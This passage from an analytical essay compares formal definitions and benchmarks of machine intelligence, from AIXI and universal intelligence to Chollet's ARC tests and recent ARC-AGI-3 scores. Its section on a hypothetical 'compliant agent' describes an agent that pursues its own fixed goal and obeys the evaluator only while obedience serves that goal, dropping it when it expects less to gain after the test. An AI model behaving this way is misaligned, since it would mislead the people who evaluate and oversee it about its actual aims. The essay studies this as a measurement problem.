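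Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight on the basis of Occam's razor, but Hibbard doubted that the razor applies here. It is a rule for preferring short answers, whereas the programs that define the environments act as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. He acknowledged that the weights must eventually shrink, because there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite. As a result, he pointed out, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. Lucky early actions in a few simple environments may then count for more than good choices in very difficult ones.

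Pareto optimality needs no weights, but it can't rank agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that every policy meets this standard, so it can't rank AIXI above an agent that does nothing. For any policy and a rival that sometimes acts differently, some computable environment leads both to the first point where they differ, then gives full reward forever for the policy's choice and none for the rival's. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well in every environment.

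### What a different reference machine can do

Changing the reference machine changes the weights by a limited amount. If one machine can simulate another with a 10-bit program, an environment is at most 10 bits more complex on the first than on the second. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines could still change how agents rank, since even 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

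Hibbard showed how much the choice of reference machine can affect the weights. He described one that runs a chosen environment when given the single-bit program "1", and runs any other program only if it starts with a long string of zeros. The chosen environment gets half of the possible weight. With 20 zeros, all the other environments together get less than a millionth. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue comes close to the maximum score.

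Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI itself is vulnerable. Their proof treats the weighted collection of environments as a single *mixture*, as though one environment had been picked at random according to its weight and the agent didn't know which. An agent's score is its expected reward in this mixture, and AIXI is the agent that maximises it. They discount rewards, so those in the distant future count for very little.

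Their central construction is the *dogmatic prior*, a prior being a set of starting probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as always doing nothing.
2. Define a special environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture for as long as the agent follows this policy. After the first departure, it pays zero for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
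3. Form a new mixture that gives the special environment a weight of one half and the ordinary mixture a tiny weight, ε/2. Every computable environment keeps some weight, so the new prior is still universal.
4. Give AIXI the new mixture as its starting beliefs.

If ε is 0.01, AIXI assigns a probability of about 99 percent to the special environment. This probability doesn't change while AIXI follows the policy, because the special environment and the ordinary mixture then produce the same evidence. Any departure from the policy leads to hell with 99 percent probability, so the expected reward for departing is less than 0.01, even if the ordinary mixture would have given the maximum reward. AIXI therefore follows the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

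This construction can push AIXI close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary version of the measure. Leike and Hutter choose a computable policy that scores almost as low as any policy can, and build the dogmatic prior around it. AIXI then follows that policy for as many steps as matter to the score.

The same thing can happen to an ordinary AIXI if the evaluator's weights change instead. Suppose nearly all the weight falls on an environment where AIXI's usual first action leads to hell and any other first action earns the full reward forever. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that happens to take a different first action scores close to 1.

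An evaluator can also bring any computable policy, including doing nothing, as close as they like to the maximum score by setting the weights with the dogmatic prior built around that policy. The policy earns no more than before in the special environment, but every policy that departs from it early earns almost nothing, so the maximum score falls. Each of these results needs its own choice of weights, so no single reference machine produces all of them.

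Requiring that the machines can easily simulate each other doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, the machine in Leike and Hutter's proof needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine. Translating in the other direction takes more bits because it includes a description of the chosen policy, but "do nothing" is easy to describe. Leike and Hutter considered requiring short translations both ways and concluded that this only shifts the problem to choosing the machine to compare against.

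Odd starting beliefs cause only a limited number of mistakes in a system that just predicts a sequence, because it sees the right answer each time. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a dogmatic AIXI that never tries the forbidden action never learns that it was harmless. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets one bit in three right, AIXI follows it and does worse than a coin toss.

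Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. They chose these weights to cause problems and call the machines that produce them unnatural, so weights from a more natural machine might still give a sensible ranking of agents. But they had no criterion for what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller had earlier tried to find one by looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Without an argument for a particular machine, the formula gives no reason to rank AIXI above an agent that does nothing.

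One response is to make use of this dependence by choosing the reference machine deliberately. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that a reference machine based on Lisp, a programming language built around lists, would favour environments that lists describe compactly, and one based on the logic language Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They suggest that any complex reference machine should closely resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in reality. Hibbard similarly proposed writing environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, because people describe the physical world largely in numerical terms.

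This would make the scores more useful, but they would lose the neutrality that Legg and Hutter wanted. An evaluator who models the machine on the human world has decided which problems matter, as Chollet does openly. Even with a realistic world, the evaluator still has to choose the goals by deciding what earns a reward in it.

### A test that a computer can run

Legg and Veness turned the formula into a practical test called the algorithmic intelligence quotient, or AIQ. They generated random programs and treated each as an environment, instead of calculating complexities. Longer programs come up less often, so a plain average of the agent's rewards gives more weight to simple environments.

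Legg and Veness used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols in which every sequence of symbols is a valid program. In each cycle, the test writes the agent's action on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol of output becomes the reward, scaled to between −100 and +100, and the next becomes the observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that produces random symbols and discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also added a bit to each program that determines whether to reverse the sign of every reward. Each world therefore comes with a goal and its opposite, and an agent that acts at random averages zero.

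For the main comparison, Legg and Veness ran most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the ranking matched their expectations. Random action scored lowest. An agent that tracks the average reward of each action but ignores observations came next, followed by three increasingly sophisticated versions of Q-learning, a method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by sampling possible futures, scored highest. In shorter trials MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn, while the order of the others stayed the same. Giving MC-AIXI more search effort consistently raised its score. Letting it learn from longer stretches of history seemed to stop helping at a depth of eight, though the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

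The order also held when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape, lengthened the observations or swapped the positions of reward and observation. But these are small changes to one machine. Legg and Veness accept that they have only one data point, though they take some comfort in BF being the first machine they tried. They also note that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. The experiment shows that one simple reference machine gives a plausible order for a handful of learning algorithms, all designed to maximise reward. It can't show how the measure would rank machines that weren't designed to do so.

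Legg and Veness did not test people, but they report an experiment by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than simple Q-learning in a different set of small environments. They suspect this happened because the patterns in those environments were random, and algorithms handle such patterns well. If so, the choice of environments can strongly affect a comparison between people and machines.

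### Giving goals their own weights

In Legg and Hutter's formula, one number covers both the world and the goal. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated them, because he wanted a measure that better fits humans and practical AI systems, which combine some generality with some specialisation. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the definition, which he calls *pragmatic general intelligence*:

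Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T), added up over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T

Here ν(μ) is the weight of an environment, and γ(g, μ) is the weight of a goal within that environment. The factor τ is 1 if the length of the period makes sense for the goal and 0 if it doesn't. For example, τ is 0 if the goal is to win a chess game and the period is one second. V is the reward the agent can expect when it pursues the goal during that period. The goal is a function that turns a history into rewards, and the agent receives this function as an input along with its observations.

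In the coin game, an evaluator could now give 90 percent of the weight to guessing correctly and 10 percent to guessing wrongly without changing the coins. Goals that people care about can have large weights even if they take long programs to describe. An evaluator could also put all the weight on counting sand, and the sand counter would do very well. But if each machine's weights were chosen to suit its own goal, the scores would no longer be on a common scale.

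Goertzel's second definition, *efficient pragmatic general intelligence*, divides the reward by the computing resources the agent used. Legg and Hutter had argued against any such adjustment. They wrote that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would also give a high score to an impossibly large table of prepared answers if it worked in enough environments. Goertzel's version avoids that result but has the same weakness as dividing optimization power by resources. An agent that gets a reward of 0.1 with one unit of computing scores higher than one that gets a reward of 1 with 20 units. He also mentions the alternative of treating low resource use as a separate objective and balancing it against the others.

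Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success is spread over contexts. If all contexts have equal weight, an agent that does equally well in eight and fails in the rest has a breadth of 3 bits, and an agent that succeeds in only one has a breadth of zero. Because the calculation first rescales each agent's successes to add up to 1, an agent that is mediocre at everything is as broad as one that is excellent at everything. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, combines breadth and skill in a single number.

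All these scores are still based on rewards. In the same work, Goertzel briefly describes a more general universal agent, whose goals can be any functions that assign numbers to possible future histories. Such an agent could value a particular course of events without receiving a reward for it. It could also have several goals, in which case it would search all programs up to a certain length and running time for those that no other program beats on one goal without doing worse on another. He does not turn this hypothetical design into a measure of intelligence.

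## How do the measures score a machine with one fixed goal?

Optimization power and universal intelligence can rank the same two machines in opposite order. A world with only eight possible end states is small enough to show the whole calculation.

### Eight end states

At the start of each run, an evaluator announces one of the eight states as the target, each with equal probability. The *fixed-goal agent* has state 1 as its goal and always reaches it, whatever the evaluator announces. The *flexible agent* takes the announced state as its goal and reaches it with probability 0.7. The *random agent* picks a state at random.

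A goal-averaged measure scores each agent by how often it reaches the announced target. The fixed-goal agent does so only when the target is state 1, so it scores 1/8, or 0.125. The flexible agent scores 0.7. The random agent has one chance in eight of hitting any target, so it also scores 0.125.

The announcement doesn't affect a goal-indexed measure such as optimization power unless the agent's preferences depend on it. Suppose each agent has one favourite state and is indifferent between the other seven. Reaching the favourite scores log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and any other result scores 0 because all eight states are at least as good. The fixed-goal agent scores 3 bits every time. The flexible agent scores 3 bits in 70 percent of runs, so it averages 2.1 bits. The random agent shows no preference, but an evaluator can assign it any single favourite, and it then averages 3/8, or 0.375 bits.

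| Agent | Average over announced targets | Average bits by its own preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-goal | 0.125 | 3 |
| Flexible | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Random | 0.125 | 0.375 |

The two measures rank the flexible agent and the fixed-goal agent in opposite order. The average also gives the fixed-goal agent the same score as a random agent, although a random agent would end up in state 1 eight times in a row only about once in 17 million attempts. The results for individual targets do show the difference. The fixed-goal agent succeeds every time when the target is state 1 and never with the other seven targets, while the random agent succeeds one time in eight with each.

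The exact tie between the fixed-goal agent and the random agent depends on weighting the goals equally. If the evaluator announces state 1 as the target half the time, the fixed-goal agent scores 0.5 and the random agent still scores 0.125. If state 1 is the target more than 70 percent of the time, the fixed-goal agent beats the flexible one.

Kosoy's method, which compares policies instead of outcomes, gives the same order when each agent is scored by its own preferences. A deterministic policy in this world assigns an end state to each of the eight announcements, so there are 8^8 policies, or about 17 million. Only one of them always leads to state 1, which gives the fixed-goal agent 24 bits. About one in 11,700 reaches the announced target at least 70 percent of the time, which gives the flexible agent about 13.5 bits. The random agent gets about 0.6 bits.

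Scoring 3 bits doesn't make the fixed-goal agent the more intelligent one, since Yudkowsky, in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, did not equate raw bits with intelligence. A ball that always rolls down a slope into state 1 would also get 3 bits if an evaluator treated that state as its goal and counted every state equally. The example of the fixed-goal agent shows only that the two kinds of measure disagree, and that the average gives a reliable machine the same score as a random one.

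### Why ignoring rewards leads to zero

Under certain conditions, the machine also ties with chance on universal intelligence. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends Legg and Hutter's framework by letting rewards range from −1 to 1, so environments can punish agents as well as reward them. Every agent and every environment then has a *dual*.

The dual of an agent acts as the original would if every reward in its history had the opposite sign. For example, the dual of an agent that repeats rewarded actions repeats punished ones, with equal ingenuity. The dual of an environment reverses the sign of the rewards it gives. If a coin game gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, its dual gives −1. When an environment's behaviour depends on past rewards, its dual behaves as the original would if those rewards had the opposite sign.

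Writing π* for the dual of agent π and μ* for the dual of environment μ, the proof goes as follows:

1. Put the dual agent in the dual environment. The run mirrors the original one, with the same actions and observations at the same probabilities, but each reward has the opposite sign. So V(π*, μ*) = −V(π, μ).
2. Taking the dual twice restores the original. Applying step 1 to the dual agent in the original environment therefore gives V(π, μ*) = −V(π*, μ).
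3. Assume that the reference machine is *symmetric*, which means that every environment has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its dual. The two then have equal weight.
4. Add up over all environments. Whatever the dual agent earns in an environment, the original agent loses in that environment's dual, which counts equally. So Υ(π*) = −Υ(π).

An agent whose actions don't depend on its rewards must score 0. Reversing the signs of the rewards doesn't change what it does, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal the negative of itself. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an agent that blindly repeats one action. For every environment where it earns a reward by luck, there is an equally weighted one where the same action earns the opposite reward.

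The same thing happens in the eight-state world if each target also has a version in which reaching it gives a reward of −1. The fixed-goal agent gains 1 when the evaluator rewards state 1 and loses 1 when the evaluator punishes it, so it averages 0, as does the random agent.

Legg and Veness saw a similar cancellation when they ran their test. To get more precise estimates, they ran each sampled program twice, once with its rewards as written and once with their signs reversed. For the random agent, the paired results had a "massive negative correlation". For the other agents, pairing typically improved efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5, because a learner can adapt to either version.

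### What the proof assumes

An agent can score exactly 0 only if rewards can be negative. In Legg and Hutter's original framework, no reward can be negative and some environments give every agent a positive reward, so every agent scores above 0. Leike and Hutter also keep rewards between 0 and 1, and they consider it natural to choose symmetric weights that put the random agent at one half. In Alexander and Hutter's version, which allows negative rewards, 0 is likewise the middle of the scale, and the lowest scores go to agents that are good at collecting punishments.

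Reversing the sign of every reward changes the agent's goal. Subtracting 1 from every reward would also produce punishments, but an agent that knew exactly how its environment gave rewards would behave as before. Alexander and Hutter note an exception for agents that can end the interaction. Nobody should walk away from a free slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but if 1 dollar were subtracted from every payout, the machine would always take between 0 and 1 dollars and anyone should leave.

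The framework also requires the sets of possible actions, observations and rewards to be finite. The sum includes only computable environments where every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1. When negative rewards are allowed, the total can fail to converge, for example if an environment alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever.

The most important assumption is that the reference machine is symmetric. Alexander and Hutter show how to convert any reference machine into a symmetric one, given a suitable way of encoding histories. Every program on the converted machine must start with the keyword POS or NEG. The program runs as usual after POS, but after NEG the machine reverses the sign of every reward the program reads or issues, so an environment and its dual have programs of equal length. The keyword serves the same purpose as the extra bit in Legg and Veness's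 test.

Without symmetry, the result can fail. A reference machine can give so much weight to an environment that rewards every agent with 1 that even an agent that does all it can to be punished gets a positive score. Alexander and Hutter argue that symmetry removes a bias, since using positive numbers for good outcomes is only a convention. That is a reasonable case for a neutral scale, but symmetry is still a choice of weights, because it makes every goal count as much as its opposite. An evaluator who wants to know how well a machine can build bridges has little reason to give equal weight to how well it can avoid building them.

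The proof covers machines that ignore rewards, which are not the same set as machines with fixed goals. Suppose the flexible agent reads the announcement but ignores rewards, so it heads for the announced state even when reaching it carries a penalty of 1. It gains 0.7 on average in the rewarding version and loses 0.7 in the punishing one, so it scores 0. Even an agent that follows every instruction perfectly would do no better if it ignored rewards. The proof doesn't cover a sand counter that responds to rewards because they help it count sand, though its goal is fixed.

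### An agent that complies for its own ends

An agent with a fixed final goal can still get a high average score. Suppose the evaluator switches off any agent that misses the announced target and gives any agent that reaches it ten more rounds with no target and no scoring. The *compliant agent*'s only goal is to visit state 1 as many times as possible. It can always reach state 1, and it reaches any other announced target with probability 0.7. When it misses, it never lands in state 1.

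If the compliant agent ignored the announcement and went straight to state 1, it would make one visit for certain and ten more in the one case in eight where state 1 was the target, for an average of 2.25. If it goes for the announced target instead, it averages 7.5 visits, so it does what the evaluator asks. It scores (1 + 7 × 0.7)/8, or about 0.74, slightly more than the flexible agent. The announced targets are instrumental goals for it, like the sand counter's boats.

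The score depends on what the agent expects to happen after the test. Expecting two more rounds would be enough to make it comply, because a 70 percent chance of two visits is better than one certain visit. If it expected only one more round, it would go straight to state 1 and its score would fall to 0.125, even though its abilities and final goal would be the same.

The compliant agent resembles the dog in Legg and Hutter's comparison, except that its goal is state 1 instead of treats. AIXI also has only one goal, which is reward. Such agents do well whenever the evaluator controls something they pursue.

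However, the compliant agent would score well on universal intelligence only if it kept expecting rewards to lead to state 1 in most of the heavily weighted environments. If it came to believe that punishments led there, it would seek punishments just as skilfully, and its score on a symmetric machine could fall far below zero.

### Taking the absolute value

One way to give such an agent credit is to take the absolute value of its score. Alexander and Hutter compare the agent to someone who answers every question wrong in a true-false test. Getting every answer wrong is as hard as getting every answer right, so an examiner might assume that the person did it on purpose. They find the same idea in Plato, where Socrates says that an ignorant person who wants to lie will sometimes tell the truth by accident, while a wise one can lie consistently. They suggest that the absolute value would fit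 Bostrom's orthogonality thesis better than the signed score, but they consider both valid, the signed score as a measure of performance and the absolute value as a measure of the ability to push rewards consistently to an extreme.

The absolute value helps only agents whose goal directly opposes the evaluator's. A person who writes "true" beside every statement because they like the word will get about half the answers right. With one point for each correct answer and minus one for each wrong answer, their total is about 0, and taking the absolute value can't raise it. The same is true of the sand counter if it ignores rewards. Taking the absolute value in each environment before averaging doesn't help either. In the eight-state world with rewards and punishments, the fixed-goal agent and the random agent would each score 0.125.

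Some agents that respond to rewards with great skill also score 0. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) consider an agent that randomly picks one of several policies at the start and follows it throughout. They prove that its score is the weighted average of the policies' scores. If the agent picks AIXI or its dual with equal probability, its score on a symmetric machine is exactly 0. On any single run, it seeks either reward or punishment with all of AIXI's ability, but its absolute score is still 0.

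Alexander and colleagues also show that a measure of this kind must give some negative scores if it gives all such agents 0. An agent's *dual* acts as the agent would if rewards and punishments were swapped, and an agent is *self-dual* if it acts the same as its dual. Agents that ignore rewards are self-dual, and so is an equal lottery between an agent and its dual, at least in every history the lottery can reach. If a weighted average of performance gives every self-dual agent 0, the lottery scores 0, so the scores of the agent and its dual must cancel. Every agent's score is therefore exactly minus its dual's.

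An owner who knew that a machine's score was negative could make the machine useful by reversing its rewards. But there may be no general way to find out whether a score is negative. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric reference machine for which no program can compute the sign of every agent's score, even if the program is allowed to fail when the score is 0. They leave open whether this is true of every symmetric reference machine.

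### Giving the agent another goal

Another fix is to ask what the agent would achieve if it had a different goal. Suppose the fixed-goal agent is a planner that has a complete map of the eight-state world and stores the number 1 in memory as its target state. If an engineer changes the 1 to a 5, the planner goes to state 5. Its score across all eight targets is 1, higher than the flexible agent's 0.7. The ball on the slope has no stored goal to change, so it still rolls into state 1.

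The planner and the ball behave identically before the change, so universal intelligence can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires examining the inside of the machine or intervening on it. Alexander and Hutter's dual needs no such access, because it reverses the rewards in the agent's history, but it works only for an agent that takes its goal from rewards. Goertzel's definition gives the agent its goal as an input, but a fixed-goal agent can ignore that input just as it can ignore rewards.

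The test works only if the goal can be changed without changing the rest of the machine. Changing one stored number seems fair, but an engineer who may change anything could turn the ball into a planner, and the score would then measure the planner instead of the ball. Skill can also be specific to a goal. If its map showed only the routes to four of the eight states, the planner would still reach state 1 every time, but its average over all eight goals would be 0.5. The sand counter might also lose much of its advantage if sieves didn't help with its new goal. That could mean it is less intelligent than it seemed, or only that it needs time to learn.

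The evaluator also has to choose and weight the replacement goals. Still, this approach removes the problem of an agent that could reach a target but has no reason to.

### Goal-completeness

*Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*, a 2023 post by Liron Shapira, defines an AI as *goal-complete* if it can take any goal as input and its actions effectively steer the future towards that goal. A goal-complete AI could pursue any other AI's goal, just as a universal Turing machine can run any other computer's program. Shapira expects AI to converge on this design, much as electronics moved from a special circuit for each product to general-purpose chips running software.

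A commenter objected that "no free lunch" theorems make the concept empty, because random actions do as well as a superintelligence when averaged over all goals. The eight-state world is a counterexample, since the flexible agent scores 0.7 and the random agent 0.125 when all eight targets have equal weight. The theorem the commenter cited concerns a search that must discover what it is optimising by trying one point after another. The agents in Hibbard's version also have to discover their goals, through rewards alone, but Shapira's machine is told its goal at the start.

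The commenter later made a better argument, that most possible goals would specify the position of every atom in the universe, and a human or a monkey would do no better than chance at achieving them. Shapira replied that the same pedantry would undermine universal computers, since most programs would produce unimaginably long and nearly random outputs that no real device could print. In defending the analogy this way, Shapira also concedes that the definition needs a restricted set of goals. Shapira restricts the claim about people in the same way, saying that many of them can produce plans that do much better than chance for a very broad range of goals.

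The definition also depends on what "effectively" means. The commenter asked whether a machine that acts randomly until it happens to hit the goal would count as goal-complete. Shapira agreed that very slow or weak steering eventually becomes a degenerate case, but did not say where the line falls. He said measurements of optimization power are hard to define, and he traced the disagreement to whether Yudkowsky's concept is coherent enough. Goal-completeness therefore identifies a kind of machine but does not give it a score.

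It also leaves unclear whether a fixed-goal agent counts as intelligent. The definition requires a machine to act towards whatever goal it is given, and the sand counter fails because it doesn't. Shapira's description of people requires only that they can produce good plans. The sand counter might meet that requirement, since it could work out an excellent plan for winning at chess and then go back to counting sand.

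## Does measuring how fast a system learns avoid the choice of goals?

Chollet's measure favours machines that become good at something new with little prior knowledge or practice. This corrects a weakness in measures of skill, but it doesn't remove the choice of goals, because a machine can only become good at a task that has a scoring rule, and someone has to write that rule.

### Why skill alone is weak evidence

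Chollet distrusts skill as evidence of intelligence because developers can increase it with built-in knowledge or training data. His example of doing so with data is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of practice. It beat the world champions in a version of the game with only a fraction of the usual characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

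Chollet's definition has five parts.

A *task* consists of a source of situations and a rule for scoring responses to them. The *scope* is the set of tasks the evaluator cares about. For each task, the system practises with feedback on material Chollet calls a *curriculum*, then takes a test during which it can't learn any more.

*Priors* are what the system already knows about the task before practice begins. *Experience* is the relevant new information it receives during practice, not the number of hours or examples. An example that teaches the system nothing new adds no experience, but if the system forgets something and has to receive it again, that information counts each time.

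*Generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond the practice. Suppose that during practice a prize is always behind a red door on the left. In the test, the prize is still behind the red door, but that door is now on the right. The shortest program that succeeds during practice may be "go left", and turning it into "go to the red door" takes extra information. If "go left" also worked in the test, the generalisation difficulty would be zero.

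### The formula

Chollet measures all three quantities with Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill in the test, and K(S) its length in bits. K(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it has X to work from. Then:

- priors = [K(S) − K(S | the system before practice)] / K(S)
- experience = [K(S | the system so far) − K(S | the system so far and the new data)] / K(S), added up over every step of practice
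- generalisation difficulty = K(S | the shortest program that succeeds in practice, and the system before practice) / K(S)

For a single task and curriculum, the score is:

weight × threshold × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The threshold is the level of skill the evaluator requires, and the weight sets how much the task matters. Chollet averages this score over the curricula that would bring the system up to the threshold, counting each according to its probability, and then over all the tasks in the scope. A system that never reaches the threshold scores zero for that task.

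Suppose two machines learn to sort parcels by an unfamiliar code, and the shortest program that passes the test is 1,000 bits long. Both machines start with 200 of those bits, so their priors are 0.2. The best rule for the practice parcels lacks 500 of the bits needed for the test, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both machines. For simplicity, let the weight times the threshold equal 1.

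The *quick learner* remembers everything it sees and passes after receiving 800 bits of relevant information. It scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. The *forgetful learner* needs much of the information repeated, so it receives 1,800 bits before it sorts parcels just as well. It scores 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8), or 0.25, although a test of skill alone would rank the two equally.

If a third machine's programmers installed the whole solution, it would pass without any practice. But it would have nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be zero.

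### Where the goals enter

The scoring rule of every task in the scope sets a goal, just as the reward rule does in each of Legg and Hutter's environments. The formula takes these rules as given.

As with any average over goals, the weights can change which machine ranks higher, and so can the thresholds. Suppose one machine learns a language quickly but levels off at 90 percent correct, while another takes much longer but reaches 98 percent. The first scores higher if the evaluator requires 80 percent, but it scores zero if the evaluator requires 95 percent.

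Chollet's measure is therefore an average over goals, adjusted for how efficiently the machine learns. This adjustment can reverse a ranking, because a machine with perfect skill can score zero. Universal intelligence, by contrast, credits reward regardless of how the agent came to earn it. But Chollet's measure still averages over goals that someone other than the machine chose.

The sand counter scores badly whether or not sand counting is in the scope. It gets no credit for the tasks it ignores, and almost none for sand counting if its designers built the skill in. It earns more only if it learned to count sand from modest practice, and even then only in proportion to that task's weight.

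An evaluator can measure how fast a system learns on the system's own goals or on goals set by someone else. For example, an evaluator could record how much practice the sand counter needs to get better at its own goal on an unfamiliar kind of beach, which would be a goal-indexed measure of learning. Chollet chose outside tasks because he wanted to compare machines with people, not because measuring efficiency required them.

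### Holding knowledge and practice constant

Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's depends on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute it exactly. He built a practical test instead, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning. People average about 30 seconds per puzzle on the first version and about 300 on the second.

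The tests try to hold priors and experience roughly constant instead of measuring them. They rely only on basic knowledge that all people share, such as that objects persist, and give only a few examples of each new rule. If everyone starts with similar knowledge and gets the same practice, differences in skill should reflect differences in efficiency.

Developers found ways around this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run the tests, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Later teams generated large numbers of artificial puzzles and trained their systems on them. The foundation believes that the leading language models, networks trained on huge amounts of text, have also been trained on many such puzzles, whether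 or not their developers intended it.

As evidence, it cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. While solving a puzzle given as grids of numbers, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the test. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material before, but it can't show how much of the score came from that. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the first version and 90.4 percent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Chollet's complaint about skill applies to these scores too, since an evaluator can't work out a model's efficiency without knowing how much it practised.

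### What players of ARC-AGI-3 must work out

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces static puzzles with 135 small video games, 110 of which the foundation keeps private. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The foundation's instructions to a model begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest of the instructions cover only how to format a reply.

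Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to infer the goal, and the ARC Prize Foundation lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities it tests, along with exploring, modelling the environment, and planning. Legg and Hutter had treated having to work out the task as a nuisance in tests on rats, but ARC-AGI-3 measures this ability by design.

Inferring a goal is different from choosing one. The foundation describes goal-setting as finding desirable future states without instructions, guided by the agent's "own intrinsic drive" and by cues in the environment. But the designers fixed each game's winning condition in advance. A player who chose instead to arrange the coloured cells in a pleasing pattern would score zero, however well it did so. The instructions are also written for a player who wants to win.

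The score for each level compares the player's actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If the baseline is 10 actions and a model takes 20, it scores 25 percent. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1 percent, though the foundation stops a model after five times the human median to save money. A model that beats the baseline on a level can earn slightly more than full marks for it, but this can't make up for levels it fails to finish. In a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first, and a player that completes only the first four can score at most 66.7 percent.

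The baseline comes from ten members of the public who tried each game for the first time. For each level, the foundation ranked those who finished by how few actions they used and took the middle one, or the one just below the middle if the number was even. It kept a game only if at least two of the ten solved it completely. Its statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would solve them all.

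The evaluator makes all of these choices, and they affect the results. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described the original rule, which used the second-best of ten players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating it. Under that rule, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25 percent. In the paper's April revision, which uses the newer rule, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50 percent and Gemini has 0.40 percent. The rule may not explain every change, because GPT 5.4 fell from 0.26 to 0.20 percent although the newer baseline is usually easier to match. The order of the models carries little information when scores are this close to zero.

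### From 0.50 percent to 99.9 percent

Scores rose slowly and then very fast. Alberto's July commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gave scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same set of private games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

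The difference came from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it carries over from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

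| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games.

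Astra's result makes earlier interpretations of the test look premature. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, discussed a preview in which the best AI system scored 12.58 percent. It took the gap between machines and people as evidence that even systems good at static puzzles lack the autonomous learning central to human intelligence. Anyone who accepted that inference should now either accept that Astra has at least some of this ability or explain why the games never measured it. ARC Prize regards the result as meaningful progress but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

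### Which system does the score describe?

Astra's two scores describe two different systems, a model with a notebook and a model with a fuller memory, rather than one model improving over time. Legg and Hutter treat an agent as just its policy. On that view, a new harness makes a new agent because it changes which actions follow a given history.

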